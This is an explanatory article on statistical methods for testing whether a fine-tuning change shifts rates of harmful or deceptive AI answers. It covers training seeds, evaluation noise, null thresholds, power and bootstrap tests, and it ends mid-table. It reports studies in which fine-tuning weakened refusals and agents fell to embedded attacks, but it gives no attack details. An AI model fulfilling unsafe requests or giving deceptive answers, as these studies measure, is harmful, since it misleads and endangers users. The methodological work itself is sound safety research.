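# Detecting small behavioural changes from fine-tuning: repeated training seeds, null thresholds and statistical power

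## Why identical training recipes give different models

Fine-tuning trains a finished language model further on a smaller set of examples, to give it a skill, a style or a set of rules. Developers often fine-tune one model many times, changing something in the data or the settings each time, and then measure how the new version behaves. One such measure is the misalignment rate, the share of a model's answers that a judge, usually a second language model, marks as harmful or deceptive. Suppose this rate more than doubles, from 0.4% to 0.9%, after a small change in training. Repeating the old training unchanged would also have produced a somewhat different rate, so the developer cannot yet say that the change caused the rise.

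Identical recipes give different models because training involves random choices. A training program shows the model its examples in small batches and, after each batch, adjusts the model's weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output. The program shuffles the examples at random and picks random starting values for new weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular fine-tuning method that uses relatively few computing resources, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, some of which start from random values. The seed is the number that fixes these random choices. A run is one complete training with a given recipe and seed, and a seed ensemble is a set of runs that share a recipe and differ only in the seed.

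A seed ensemble here is a set of models kept separate so that the experimenter can see the differences between them. "Ensemble" more commonly means a set of models whose outputs are averaged to give one better predictor. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) do this in *Pre-training under infinite compute* with models that differ only in the seed.

### What a seed fixes and what it leaves open

Two runs with the same recipe and the same seed often give different models, although in principle they should give the same one. The *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026), which documents a set of fine-tuning experiments, states that a second run with the same seeds reproduces the data and its split exactly but may not reproduce every trained weight bit for bit, because the software does not force the graphics processors (GPUs) to compute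 deterministically.

Rounding can make the same calculation give different results. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can depend on the type of chip, the number of chips sharing the work and the number of requests handled in one batch. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effect on already trained models. They used greedy decoding, in which a model always outputs its most probable next token (a word or a piece of one), so the output should not depend on chance. They varied only the chip type, the number of chips and the batch size, in twelve combinations. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage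 points across the twelve combinations. With 32-bit numbers, the variation disappeared. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding error can change which one the model picks, and every later token is then based on different text.

That was a bad case because the test was small and the answers were very long. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) compares one fine-tuned model's responses to the same requests on two GPUs. The tokens differed in about 58% of calls, but accuracy never differed by more than 0.010. Individual answers can change a good deal while the average over many of them hardly changes.

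Rounding errors have more time to build up in training, because each step starts from the weights left by the previous one. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a network, disturbed one of them, and removed all other randomness from training. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to make the copies reach different solutions. Pre-trained networks, which fine-tuning starts from, were orders of magnitude more stable, although this varied greatly between tasks. However, more pre-training sometimes made language models less stable.

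In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) repeated the whole pre-training of a one-billion-parameter model from the same seed. They gave every model the same safety training and compared which prompts each one failed to refuse. Models pre-trained from the same seed resembled each other only slightly more than models from different seeds did (a correlation of 0.844 against 0.814). Two models built on the same pre-training run reached 0.985. Pre-training is far longer than fine-tuning, so these figures do not carry over to a short LoRA run. But they are a reason to be cautious about training once with a change and once without it under the same seed, and assuming that the randomness cancels. Changing the data or a setting disturbs training, and the two runs may drift apart for reasons that have little to do with the content of the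 change.

### How far the seed moves a score

The classic demonstration is *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), in which Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model that is tiny by current standards. They trained it 2,100 times on four classification tasks and, within each task, changed only the random seeds. One seed set the starting values of a new final layer, which held 0.0006% of the model's weights, and another set the order of the training data. They trained a model for every pairing of the two, using 25 seeds of each kind on each of three small tasks and 15 of each kind on a larger one.

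On the small tasks, the scores had standard deviations of 0.061, 0.069 and 0.101 on scales with a maximum of 1. The two kinds of seed contributed about equally to this variation. On the larger task, which had 67,000 training examples instead of a few thousand, the standard deviation was only 0.0028. Some of the spread on the small tasks came from failed runs that did about as well as always guessing the most frequent label. On two of the tasks, these failures split the scores into two clusters, which a standard deviation describes poorly. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the best run scored 77.3%, about seven points above earlier published results for the same model. This gain came from picking the best of 625 seeds, but it would have looked like real progress if it had been reported for a new training method.

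In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured something closer to the behaviour in the opening example than classification accuracy is. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and they tested how repeatable that finding is. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, with LoRA on two sets of ordinary instructions, using five seeds for each combination, and saved a copy after each of five passes through the data. Each copy responded to 440 unsafe requests, and a judge model counted how many it fulfilled.

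In the most extreme case, the one-billion-parameter model after four passes through one dataset, the share was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. The model was run at temperature 0.7, where it picks its words partly at random, so the nine-point gap reflects both the training seed and random word choice. With 440 requests and a rate near 0.8, random word choice alone can produce a standard deviation of up to about two points, and this gap was the widest of many. The runs still differed at temperature 0, where the seed should account for nearly all of the variation.

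Variation between seeds matters more when the effect being measured is small. Fine-tuning raised the harmfulness score above the original model's in every combination, and the variation between seeds was too small to cast doubt on that increase. Temperature had a smaller effect. Llama gave more harmful answers on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges over five seeds overlapped so much that, as Fraser and colleagues point out, a team that trained only one model could have reached a different conclusion.

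### Noise in the measurement

A score also varies when the model stays fixed. This evaluation noise comes from the choice of prompts, the sampled answers and the judge.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the first two. Some questions draw worse answers than others, which gives a variance between questions. The model also answers the same question differently from one attempt to the next, which gives a variance between answers. For a test with N questions and K answers to each,

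variance of the score = (variance between questions + variance between answers / K) / N

so asking each question more often shrinks only the second part, and a test with few questions stays noisy however often the model answers them. Wording matters too. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures it by putting each question to a model in thirty phrasings, separately from ten repeats of one phrasing. (The repeats use ten "seeds", but these govern the sampled answers. Papers use the word for both things, and a spread "over seeds" may involve no retraining at all.)

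Different judge models also give different scores. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), the choice of judge model accounted for about 9% of the variance in scores overall and 44% on summaries. Upgrading the judge between two measurements may therefore produce an apparent change in behaviour when there was none. Using the same judge for both arms of the experiment (the runs with the change and the runs without it) removes most of this problem, but the judge may still score answers differently if fine-tuning makes them shorter or more formal.

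Evaluation noise can easily be mistaken for seed variance. A medical imaging paper, *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026), reported scores with a standard deviation of 0.08 across training seeds. The researchers then froze one model and repeated only the scoring twenty times, using language models as before, and the standard deviation was 0.09. Much of the apparent difference between trained models was therefore scoring noise. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, repeated evaluations of fixed models varied by 0.2 to 1.2 points. Three separate training runs had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, although three values give only a rough estimate. Scoring one fixed model several times takes little compute and lets a developer estimate how much of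 the spread between runs came from training.

### Why more answers cannot replace more runs

Suppose an experimenter trains several runs in one arm, scores each run separately and takes the mean. If the evaluation noise is independent from run to run,

variance of the arm's mean = (seed variance + evaluation variance per run) / number of runs

Seed variance here is the variance in true scores between runs that differ only in the seed, where a true score is the score a model would get from an unlimited evaluation. Using more prompts and more answers per prompt can reduce the evaluation variance to almost nothing. It does not reduce the seed variance, because more answers from one model give no information about how another run would have turned out. Only averaging over more runs reduces the contribution of both to the variance of the mean score.

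The opening example shows the size of the problem if we assume that the true misalignment rate averages 0.9% across seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, and that each answer is an independent draw. The 0.3 is an invented figure.

| Runs in the arm | Answers per run | Standard deviation of the arm's mean (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.30 |
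| 5 | 1,000 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 20,000 | 0.14 |

Increasing the number of answers from one model from 1,000 to 100,000 lowers the standard deviation from 0.42 points to about 0.30, which is the variation between training runs that more answers can't remove. Averaging five runs with 1,000 answers each lowers it to about 0.19, with a twentieth as many answers. The variance of the difference between two arms' means is the sum of their variances, so with one run per arm and 100,000 answers from each, the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.43 points. The observed rise of 0.5 points is barely larger than that.

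The same division by the number of runs appears in real data from Chang and colleagues, who estimated how often models pre-trained on a given dataset fail to refuse. The standard error was 3.44 points with one model and 1.99 points with three separately pre-trained models, which is 3.44 divided by the square root of three. The seed of the later safety training, the closest thing in their study to a fine-tuning seed, accounted for 19% of the variance between models.

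Cost is the main reason people don't repeat training runs. *Signal and Noise* (2025) defines seed noise as the standard deviation of final scores over several training runs, calls it too expensive to estimate for large models, and proposes using the variation between the last checkpoints of a single run instead. That is a reasonable compromise for pre-training, but a LoRA run costs far less, so cost is a weaker reason not to repeat it.

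The formula assumes that evaluation noise is independent between runs, which isn't true when all runs share the same prompts. If every model answers the same 50 questions and these happen to be unusually provocative, every score goes up together. This shared shift cancels when two arms are compared, which is a good reason to use the same questions throughout. But the training change may have a strong effect on those 50 questions and a weak effect on others, and detecting this requires more questions rather than more runs.

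### Null, threshold and power

To judge a difference of 0.5 points, the developer needs to know what differences appear when the recipe has not changed. If the developer trained the old recipe many times, then repeatedly split the runs at random into two arms and subtracted one mean from the other, the spread of these differences would be the null distribution. The null threshold is the size that these differences exceed only at a chosen rate, usually 5%. A difference above the threshold counts as a detection, and a detection without any real effect is a false alarm. Developers can estimate the threshold from a modest number of runs of the old recipe.

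A test with a low rate of false alarms can still miss real effects. Its power is the probability that it detects a true effect of a given size. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a design detects with a stated power, usually 80%. It is larger than the threshold, because when the true effect is exactly as large as the threshold, noise pushes the measured difference below it about half the time. So "no significant change" from a design with one or two runs per arm may mean only that the design could not have detected a change large enough to matter.

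### Two models, or two recipes

Whether variation between training seeds matters depends on what the developer wants to know. A company choosing which of two finished models to release only needs to know whether those two differ, so seed variation is irrelevant. With enough prompts and answers, it can find out using existing tests that require no retraining.

The other question is whether the training change shifts behaviour on average across seeds. This matters when deciding whether to keep the change, or when studying whether a certain kind of data causes misalignment in general. Each finished model then counts as one observation, however many answers are sampled from it. Chang and colleagues compared 25 pre-training datasets by how often the resulting models failed to refuse. In 23.4% of comparisons between two datasets, using one model from each gave the opposite order from using the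 average of six models from each.

With 100,000 answers from each model, the developer in the opening example could be almost certain that the new model misbehaves more often than the old one, which is worth knowing before a release. But the training change may still have had no effect, because another run of the old recipe might also have given a rate of 0.9%. The common mistake is to use the narrow error bars from comparing the two models as the error bars for the effect of the training change. This treats each model's 100,000 answers as 100,000 observations of its training recipe, which was run only once.

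## The method step by step, with a worked example

Most of the work in testing a training change comes before the first changed run.

1. Fix the behaviour score: the prompts, the number of answers to each, the temperature, the judge model and its instructions.
2. Train control runs, each with its own seed, that match the planned changed runs in everything but the change.
3. Score each control run separately.
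4. Draw two groups at random from the control scores, as large as the two arms will be, and record the difference between their means. Repeat this many times.
5. Take the 95th percentile of these differences, ignoring their sign, as the null threshold.
6. Add an assumed shift to every score in one of the groups, repeat the draws, and count how often the difference exceeds the threshold. This share is the power for a shift of that size.
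7. If the power is good enough, train and score the changed runs and compare them with the controls once.

The order matters because a developer who has seen the changed runs can unintentionally choose the prompts or judge that make the difference look largest.

If the change adds 500 examples to the training data, the controls should get 500 neutral examples. Otherwise the controls train for fewer steps, and the extra training alone may shift behaviour in the changed runs. The evaluation must also stay the same. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025), a study of models that correct errors in program code, added two training seeds to each arm after the original runs. The training code had changed slightly by then, but the researchers scored all six models, old and new, with one frozen copy of the evaluation code on identical test files.

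### Eight control runs

All the data in this example are invented. A developer plans to add a batch of sales dialogues to a model's fine-tuning data and worries that this will make the model more deceptive. The score is the percentage of 10,000 answers that a judge marks as deceptive. Eight control runs score

3.1, 4.0, 2.6, 3.7, 4.4, 3.3, 2.9 and 4.0%.

Their mean is 3.5%. The squared deviations from the mean add up to 2.72, and dividing by seven and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.62 points. The developer can do four runs with the change.

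In step 4, a program draws eight of these scores to represent the control arm and four to represent the changed arm. It draws with replacement, so the same score can appear more than once, because the two groups need twelve scores and there are only eight. This is a form of the bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty of a statistic by recomputing it on many samples drawn with replacement from the data. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) recommends drawing samples of a different size from the original to see what an experiment of that size would show. It also recommends at least 10,000 draws when accuracy matters, because 1,000 leave visible noise in the tails of the distribution, where the threshold lies. More draws make the threshold more repeatable but add no information about the recipe, because the data still come from only eight runs.

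Both groups come from the same eight runs, so the true difference is zero and the recorded differences estimate the null distribution. About 95% of them are smaller than 0.70 points, which is the bootstrap threshold.

The same number can be calculated without resampling. Because the bootstrap draws from the eight scores themselves, the variance of each draw is 2.72 / 8 = 0.34. The variance of the difference between a mean of eight draws and a mean of four is 0.34 × (1/8 + 1/4) = 0.1275, so its standard deviation is 0.357 points. A normal distribution has 95% of its values within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre, which here is 1.96 × 0.357 = 0.70 points.

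### Why 0.70 is too low

If run scores are normally distributed, a developer who repeated this whole experiment many times with a harmless change, training new controls each time, would get a false alarm in about 11% of the experiments instead of 5%. There are two reasons.

The smaller problem is that resampling understates the variance. The bootstrap treats the eight scores as the whole population and measures their spread around their own mean. That mean is closer to the eight scores, in squared distance, than the true mean is, so the spread comes out too small. The usual formula for a standard deviation corrects for this by dividing by seven instead of eight, but resampling doesn't. With n scores, the bootstrap's standard deviation is too small by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), or 0.935 for eight runs. The error grows quickly with fewer runs. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*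 mentions a British survey of welfare fraud with only two people in each subgroup, where the factor was √(1/2), so the standard error would have been 29% too small. Resampling within arms of two runs each would understate it by the same amount.

The larger error is in the multiplier. The figure of 1.96 is correct when the standard deviation is known, but here it is an estimate from eight runs. Sometimes the estimate is too low and sometimes too high, and the extra false alarms in the first case outnumber those avoided in the second. Student's t distribution allows for this. It has a different multiplier for each number of degrees of freedom, which here is the number of control runs minus one. For seven degrees of freedom the multiplier is 2.36, and the threshold becomes

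2.36 × 0.62 × √(1/8 + 1/4) ≈ 0.90 points.

Correcting only the variance would still leave about 9% false alarms, and correcting only the multiplier about 6%.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, found much the same with real training runs. They used reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, to make a simulated animal run. They compared two groups of five runs that had the same algorithm and settings and differed only in their seeds. A bootstrap test still found a significant difference, and so did Welch's t-test, a version of the t-test that lets the two groups have different variances. The p-value from Welch's test, the probability of a difference at least this large when there is no true one, was 0.031.

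To see how often this happens, Colas and colleagues took 42 runs of one algorithm and repeatedly split a random selection into two equal groups. With five runs per group, the bootstrap test gave a false alarm about 10% of the time. Welch's test gave fewer, but still somewhat more than 5%, perhaps because the scores seemed to fall into two clusters. Their bootstrap resamples each arm separately, so it differs slightly from the procedure above, but it fails for the same reason. They advise against using the bootstrap test with fewer than 20 runs.

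### Better thresholds

The simplest remedy is to use the t-based threshold of 0.90 and treat the bootstrap as a rough guide. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) uses a t-based threshold for sparse autoencoders, tools that break a language model's internal activity into separate features. Chanin scored one autoencoder five times with different random seeds and calculated how far apart two single scores must be to count as different. With four degrees of freedom, they must differ by 2.78 × √2, or 3.93, standard deviations, whereas the normal multiplier would have given 2.77. These seeds affected only the evaluation, so the threshold does not account for variation from retraining, but the calculation for training seeds is the same.

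More control runs also help because they improve the estimate of the standard deviation. With 20 controls, the uncorrected bootstrap threshold would give about 7% false alarms. If 20 runs of one recipe take too much compute, researchers can combine repeats of several similar recipes. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, trained 123 models to compare tokenizers, the components that cut text into tokens. They repeated training with new seeds for only five tokenizers and pooled the five variances, giving more weight to those with more degrees of freedom. Pooling works if the recipes have roughly the same seed variance, which is hard to confirm from a few runs of each.

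For their overall scores, Meister and colleagues set the threshold at about twice the standard deviation of the difference between two runs. For single languages they use a much looser rule, calling a difference "larger than seed variation" when it exceeds one seed standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed, two runs that differ only in the seed would exceed this looser threshold about 48% of the time, so exceeding it is very weak evidence of a real difference between any one pair of models.

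A permutation test doesn't require an estimate of the standard deviation. A program takes the twelve scores, goes through every way of labelling four of them "changed", and counts how many labellings give a difference at least as large as the real one. If the change has no effect, the labels are arbitrary, and the real labelling is no more likely than any other to give a large difference. There are 495 ways to choose four scores from twelve, so the p-value can be as low as 1/495, or about 0.002.

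With only three runs per arm, there are 20 possible labellings, so a two-sided p-value cannot fall below 2/20 = 0.10 and the test cannot reach the 5% level. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* uses a rank-based test with three runs per arm and reports exactly 0.10 on every metric. Every run in one arm had beaten every run in the other, which is the strongest result this design can produce. With four runs per arm, the minimum p-value falls to 0.029.

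Permutation tests have another advantage when the score measures a rare behaviour. Rates close to zero tend to be skewed, with a few runs far above the rest, and the t-test handles skewed data badly when the arms differ in size. In an example from *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, a telephone company's repair times for 1,664 of its own customers and 23 of its competitors' customers gave a p-value of 0.0045 with a standard t-test and 0.017 with a permutation test. The legal cut-off was 0.01, so only the t-test gave a significant result. Arms of eight and four runs are much less unequal, but equal arms are safer.

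### What four changed runs can detect

With the threshold at 0.90, the developer can estimate the power before training anything else. Adding a shift to one group of resampled scores gives a slightly too optimistic estimate, because the resampled scores vary too little. Multiplying their deviations from the mean by √(8/7) corrects this, and the difference between the arms then has a standard deviation of 0.38 points.

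A true rise of 0.5 points would cross the threshold only about 15% of the time. For 80% power, the true rise must exceed the threshold by 0.84 standard deviations, so the minimum detectable effect is 0.90 + 0.84 × 0.38 = 1.22 points, or about a third of the control rate. A developer who would worry about a rise of half a point needs a larger experiment before going further.

Suppose the developer goes ahead anyway, and the four changed runs score 3.4, 5.1, 4.6 and 4.1%. Their mean is 4.3%, 0.8 points above the controls. This would count as a detection under the bootstrap threshold of 0.70, but not under the t-based threshold. It is also not a detection under the permutation test, where 39 of the 495 labellings give a difference of 0.8 or more in either direction (p = 0.079).

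The design would usually miss a real rise of 0.8 points, so this result is not evidence that the sales dialogues are harmless. Training a few more changed runs and testing again because the result came close to the threshold would raise the rate of false alarms, unless the plan allowed for a second test and set a stricter threshold. It is cleaner to use these twelve runs as a pilot and plan a new experiment of the right size.

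### How many runs an effect needs

Suppose both arms have n runs and the run scores have variance σ². The difference between the two means then has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). The threshold is z_α/2 of these standard deviations, where z_α/2 is the normal quantile for the false-alarm rate (1.96 for a two-sided rate of 5%). To exceed the threshold with the desired power, the true effect must lie a further z_β standard deviations above it, where z_β is the normal quantile for the power (0.84 for 80%). So

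effect = (z_α/2 + z_β) × σ × √(2/n)

and solving for n gives

n = 2 (z_α/2 + z_β)² × σ² / effect².

With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the factor in front of σ²/effect² is 2 × 2.80² ≈ 15.7. For a 0.5-point effect and the variance of 0.389 from the eight controls, n = 15.7 × 0.389 / 0.25 = 24.4, so each arm needs 25 runs. The formula treats σ as known. Allowing for the fact that it is estimated adds about one run per arm at this size, and matters more when n is small. Halving the effect quadruples the number of runs, because the effect is squared in the formula.

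Enlarging only one arm helps little. If the developer kept the eight controls and trained an unlimited number of changed runs, the control mean would still have a standard deviation of 0.62/√8 = 0.22 points. The minimum detectable effect would still be about 0.62 points, so adding changed runs could never give 80% power to detect a 0.5-point effect.

The least certain input to the calculation is σ. If eight runs from a normal distribution have an observed standard deviation of 0.62, the 95% confidence interval for the true value is 0.41 to 1.27. Detecting a 0.5-point effect takes 11 runs per arm at the lower end of that interval and 102 at the upper end. A pilot of three runs would leave a much wider range. A threshold is also uncertain, because a null measured once is itself an estimate with sampling error, as *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of models trained on their own output, points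 out.

Colas and colleagues show that a small pilot can lead to too few runs in the main experiment. By their calculation for a one-sided test, detecting an effect of 0.9 true standard deviations takes 17 runs per arm. A pilot of five runs can easily put the standard deviation 40% too low, and the same calculation then gives only 7 runs per arm. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs and more runs in the main experiment than the formula requires.

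They also work through a comparison of two variants of a learning algorithm. With five runs each, the scores differed by 1,382 points and Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.1. From the standard deviations of 1,341 and 990, they calculated a 51% chance of missing a true difference of that size. Ten runs each would reduce this to 19%, and when they ran ten, the p-value was 0.0037. For the two-sided test, the formula above gives 12 runs each. They took the effect size from the five-run pilot, which is risky because a difference estimated from so few runs is very noisy. It is better to plan for the smallest effect that would change the decision.

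### Runs or answers

The variance of 0.389 includes evaluation noise. If each answer is an independent draw with a 3.5% chance of being deceptive, 10,000 answers give an evaluation variance of 0.034 squared points. The remaining 0.355 comes from the seed, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.60 points. The developer can use these two variances to work out how many runs other evaluation sizes would need.

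| Answers per run | Standard deviation of a run's score (points) | Runs per arm for a 0.5-point effect | Answers in both arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.02 | 65 | 65,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 44 | 88,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.62 | 25 | 500,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.60 | 23 | 4,600,000 |

Increasing the number of evaluated answers from 1,000 to 10,000 reduces the number of runs needed per arm by 19, but increasing it again to 100,000 removes only two more. Each arm needs at least 23 runs, however many answers are evaluated.

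Which row is cheapest depends on what a run costs compared with an answer. The total cost is lowest when

answers per run = √(variance of one answer / seed variance × cost of a run / cost of an answer).

The variance of one answer is 0.035 × 0.965, or about 338 squared percentage points. If training a run costs as much as generating and judging 10,000 answers, the cheapest design has 30 runs per arm and about 3,100 answers per run. It costs about a fifth less than either 25 runs with 10,000 answers each or 44 runs with 1,000 each. If training costs ten times as much, the best number of answers per run rises to about 9,800. Total cost changes little near the minimum, so a rough estimate of the training and answer costs is good enough.

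Treating answers as independent probably overstates the evaluation noise when every run answers the same prompts. Scoring one fixed model several times gives a better estimate. Claims about prompts outside the set require resampling both the prompts and the runs.

### Checking the finished test

Trying the test on cases where the answer is known can reveal problems that the formula does not. The test should report a difference in about 5% of null pairs, which are comparisons between runs that do not truly differ. The experimenter can also add shifts of known size, called planted effects, which the test should detect as often as the power calculation predicts.

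Null pairs must come from runs that did not help to set the threshold. The eight invented controls give a bootstrap threshold of 0.81 points for two groups of four. There are 35 ways to divide these controls into two halves, and the difference exceeds 0.81 in two of them (5.7%). The threshold therefore seems right, but with new runs it would produce false alarms about 11% of the time, as before. The check is misleading because the threshold's spread was estimated from the same scores used to check it. Colas and colleagues avoid this by recomputing the whole test, including the standard deviations, from the runs in each split.

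Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, use both kinds of check, but they retrain no models, so their seeds affect only the evaluation. They test AI agents, which are language models that use software tools, on 400 tasks that each contain an attack, and measure the percentage of attacks that succeed. A Python seed happens to determine the order in which the benchmark lists the tools, and an attack may succeed when the attacker's tool is listed first but fail when it is listed last. For the agent Llama-3.1-8B, two seeds gave different outcomes on 14% of the tasks on average.

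Bounite and Iklassov's null pairs are runs of the same undefended agent with different seeds. They calculated the variance they would expect in the attack success rate if every task varied independently. The actual variance, averaged over seven agents, was 1.7 times as large. One seed reorders the tools in every task at once, so many tasks can shift together, and a test that treats the 400 tasks as independent then understates the uncertainty. When they shuffled the tools separately for each task, the ratio fell to 0.9. This remedy isn't available in fine-tuning, because a training seed affects all of a model's answers and can't be changed for each question.

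Null pairs also need careful interpretation when there are few runs. McNemar's test, which compares two runs task by task using only the tasks where they differ, found a significant difference in 3 of 52 null pairs. That is close to 5%, but some pairs share runs, so the count is weaker evidence than 52 independent pairs would give. In a separate resampling experiment with no planted effect, the same test on single runs found a significant difference 22.3% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B, because some of that agent's few seeds happened to give significantly different results.

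To plant the effects, Bounite and Iklassov took twelve runs of an agent, each with the tools shuffled separately, and assigned six at random to each arm. They picked tasks at random and made the attack fail on them in every run of one arm, as a defence might. They repeated this 2,000 times for each size of effect. They used the permutation test to compare the averages of the two arms, and McNemar's test to compare one run from each. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were as follows.

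| Planted effect (points) | Permutation test, 6 runs per arm | Permutation test, 4 runs per arm | McNemar's test, 1 run per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 21.2% | 10.0% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 74.5% | 27.6% | 12.8% |
| 3 | 100% | 65.0% | 29.5% |

Six runs per arm nearly always find an effect that one run per arm misses about 70% of the time. The exact percentages are less reliable because all the repetitions reuse the same twelve runs, and Bounite and Iklassov say the rates only illustrate the power. For the same reason, the first row does not measure the false-alarm rate.

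A developer can do the same with fine-tuned models by adding a fixed shift to the scores of half of a fresh set of control runs. This shift is likely to be easier to detect than a real effect of the same average size, because a real training change may have a strong effect under one seed and almost none under another, which adds variance to the changed arm that a fixed shift does not. Adding the shift directly to the scores also doesn't test whether the prompts would bring out the behaviour or whether the judge would recognise it.

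## MultiBERTs: resampling seeds and test items together

The worked example resampled only the scores of whole runs, so its threshold applies only to the prompts that the developer chose. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) introduced the seed-level bootstrap for language models in *The MultiBERTs*. Their method, the Multi-Bootstrap, resamples training seeds and test items together. They also released 25 new versions of BERT, the small language model that Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned 2,100 times.

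### Twenty-five versions of one model

Google had released one copy of BERT, and thousands of papers reported results on it. Most of the researchers wanted to draw conclusions about the procedure behind it, meaning the architecture, data and training method, but the copy came from a single run of that procedure.

Sellam and colleagues therefore repeated the pre-training 25 times, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips. They then fine-tuned each model five times on each of several language tasks, which gave 125 fine-tuned models per task. On most tasks the original BERT scored within the range of the new models. However, it beat all 25 at recognising duplicate questions and did worse than them at answering questions about a text. Small differences in the training recipe may partly explain these gaps.

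The pre-training seed mattered most on unfamiliar data. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, two models gave the same answer to 93.6% of ordinary test items if they shared their pre-training and 90.1% if they did not. On examples designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts, agreement fell to 88.3% and 81.9% respectively, and accuracy varied by nearly 20 points across pre-training seeds. Safety tests also tend to use prompts unlike the fine-tuning data, so a small seed effect on ordinary test items is only weak evidence that the effect will be small on safety tests.

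### One resample, step by step

The Multi-Bootstrap starts from a table of results with a row for each test item and a column for each pre-training seed.

1. Draw as many seeds as the table has, with replacement.
2. Draw as many test items as the table has, with replacement.
3. For each drawn seed, recompute the score on the drawn items.
4. Average these scores over the drawn seeds.
5. To compare two arms, do this for both and subtract.
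6. Repeat the whole procedure many times. The paper uses 1,000 resamples.

Suppose a developer has three pre-trained models, makes a changed version of each, and tests all six models on the same four prompts. The invented figures below show how much the change raised the percentage of harmful answers.

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Prompt B | 0 | 10 | −10 |
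| Prompt C | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Prompt D | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The averages for the three seeds are 15, 10 and 0 points, so the estimated effect is a rise of 8.3 points. In one resample, the program draws seeds 1, 3 and 3 and prompts A, B, B and D. Seed 1 averages (20 + 0 + 0 + 10) / 4 = 7.5 points, and seed 3 averages (0 − 10 − 10 + 0) / 4 = −5. Because seed 3 counts twice, the resampled effect is (7.5 − 5 − 5) / 3 = −0.8 points. This resample leaves out seed 2 and prompt C, which both showed a clear rise.

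The middle 95% of the resampled effects gives a 95% confidence interval. The one-sided p-value for a claimed rise is the share of resampled effects below zero, so this resample would add one to the count.

In the worked example, both groups came from the controls, so the null distribution was centred on zero. Here each arm's scores come from its own models, so the resampled effects are centred on the observed 8.3 points. The p-value depends on the assumption that they scatter around 8.3 as estimates from new experiments would scatter around the true effect. If the true effect is zero and the scatter is symmetrical, a chance rise of 8.3 points or more is as likely as a resampled effect below zero, since zero is 8.3 points below the centre.

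Every seed must get the same draw of prompts. All the models share the error that comes from the choice of prompts, and separate draws would average it out as if each model had taken its own test. With a common draw, the variance of the estimated effect is roughly

variance between seeds / number of seeds + variance between items / number of items.

A smaller third term comes from particular models reacting to particular items.

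### Shared and separate pre-training

In the example, each changed model has an unchanged partner with the same pre-training, so the program draws one set of seeds and uses it for both arms. Sellam and colleagues call this a paired design. If one pre-trained model is prone to harmful answers, both of its versions score high, and subtracting one arm's score from the other's cancels the shared part.

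If the arms come from separate pre-training runs, the program draws seeds independently for each arm but still uses the same items for both. This unpaired version assumes that the seed errors in the two arms are uncorrelated. If they are positively correlated, the interval will be too wide, which is the safer mistake. There is little reason to expect a negative correlation, which would make the interval too narrow.

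Pairing works because both versions start from the same trained weights. Reusing a seed number for two separate pre-training runs helps much less. Chang and colleagues found that two models pre-trained from the same seed were hardly more alike than models pre-trained from different seeds.

Sometimes only one copy of the baseline exists, as with the original BERT, so the bootstrap can measure uncertainty only in the new arm. On one question-answering test, the new models beat the original by 1.9 to 2.9 points (95% interval). This is good evidence that the new recipe beats that copy, but it doesn't show how a second run of the original recipe would have scored.

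### Reducing gender bias

The main application in *The MultiBERTs* measures gender bias in systems that work out which person a pronoun refers to. The test sentences cover 60 occupations, with male, female and neutral pronouns. The bias score is the correlation, across occupations, between the system's gender bias and US statistics on the gender of people in each job. Lower scores mean less bias.

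Sellam and colleagues continued pre-training all 25 models for 50,000 steps on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns. The original models' bias scores ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pre-training seed, and the scores after the extra training ranged from 0.0 to 0.4. Comparing only one model from each group could therefore have suggested that the extra training increased bias. Across all the models, the average bias score fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001 with the paired Multi-Bootstrap), while accuracy hardly changed.

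The MultiBERTs paper also trained 25 models from scratch on the swapped text to see whether this reduced bias more than the short extra training did. These models had no matching models in the other arm, so the comparison was unpaired. The result depended on what the bootstrap resampled.

| Resampled | Difference in bias score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
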